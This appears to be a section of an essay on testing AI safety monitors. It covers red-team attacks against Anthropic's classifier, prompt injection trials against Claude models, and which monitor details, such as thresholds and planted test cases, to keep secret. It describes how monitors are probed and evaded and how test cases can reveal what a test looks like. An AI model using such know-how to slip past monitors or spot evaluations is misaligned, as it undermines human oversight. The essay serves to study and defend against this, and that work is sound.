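### What a successful repair shows

During Apollo Research's two-week test of Anthropic's classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The test is a good example of how to find and fix a monitor's weaknesses. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones, with recommendations. After the repairs, Apollo tested the classifier again on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen.

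The 7% covers both sets, including the attacks Anthropic studied while making the repairs, so the unseen attacks are better evidence. If the old miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, catching half of the earlier misses and losing 2% of the earlier catches would lower it to about 8% (6% plus 2% of the remaining 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic studied.

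The test doesn't show how much the classifier misses in real use, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% that way. Anthropic also didn't report whether the repairs led to more false alarms, which could matter more to a company with few real cases. The attacks date from before the repairs, and someone who studied the repaired version might find new weaknesses, so the next round will need new attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) presents the work as a pilot for developing such a testing method.

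Another test that Anthropic commissioned shows how quickly results can go out of date. Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the classifier. But the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is evidence about attacks that carry over from one model to the next and weaker evidence about attacks designed for the new ones. The comparison also included an OpenAI system, but OpenAI released a new version about a week before Anthropic published the results.

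### What to publish and what to keep secret

A company that publishes its exact rules makes them easier to avoid. McKenzie observes that adversaries can often read fixed rules, sometimes by design, whereas a learned model can adapt as behaviour changes. Anything on the public web may also end up in the training data of future AI agents, so a published set of planted cases could teach them what a test looks like.

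McKenzie also describes a way to act on a secret signal without revealing it. Investigators use the signal to choose whom to examine, then base the case on discrepancies they find in ordinary records. A request monitor could similarly use a secret feature to flag the migration agent's message for a reviewer, who then blocks it because the database shows that the read-only account can export the records. The reviewer can give the employee that reason, which is true and which anyone can check.

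But this approach hides why the investigation began. If the secret signal keeps flagging one team's agents for a bad reason, the team will see only a series of individually justified reviews and have no way to challenge the pattern. Secrecy can also protect a poor monitor from criticism. GovAI found that outsiders already can't judge how effective monitoring is overall at Anthropic and OpenAI from what those companies have published.

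Secrecy is also temporary, because every block reveals something about the rules, just as AT&T's cut-offs once revealed its limits to telephone fraudsters. A monitor that depends on secrecy is therefore weak, and it is sensible to test monitors against the well-informed opponent that Dalvi and colleagues assume.

The details most worth keeping secret are those that help someone avoid detection but do little to help employees understand how the monitor treats them, such as exact thresholds and the current planted cases. The company can publish which channels it monitors, what kinds of request it blocks, how long it keeps the records, how to appeal and how often the monitor is wrong. Employees also need to know that password requests are checked against the ticket. Disclosing this does little harm, because an agent can't pass the check without a ticket that supports the request. An outside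 auditor could run the planted cases and publish the score without revealing the cases.
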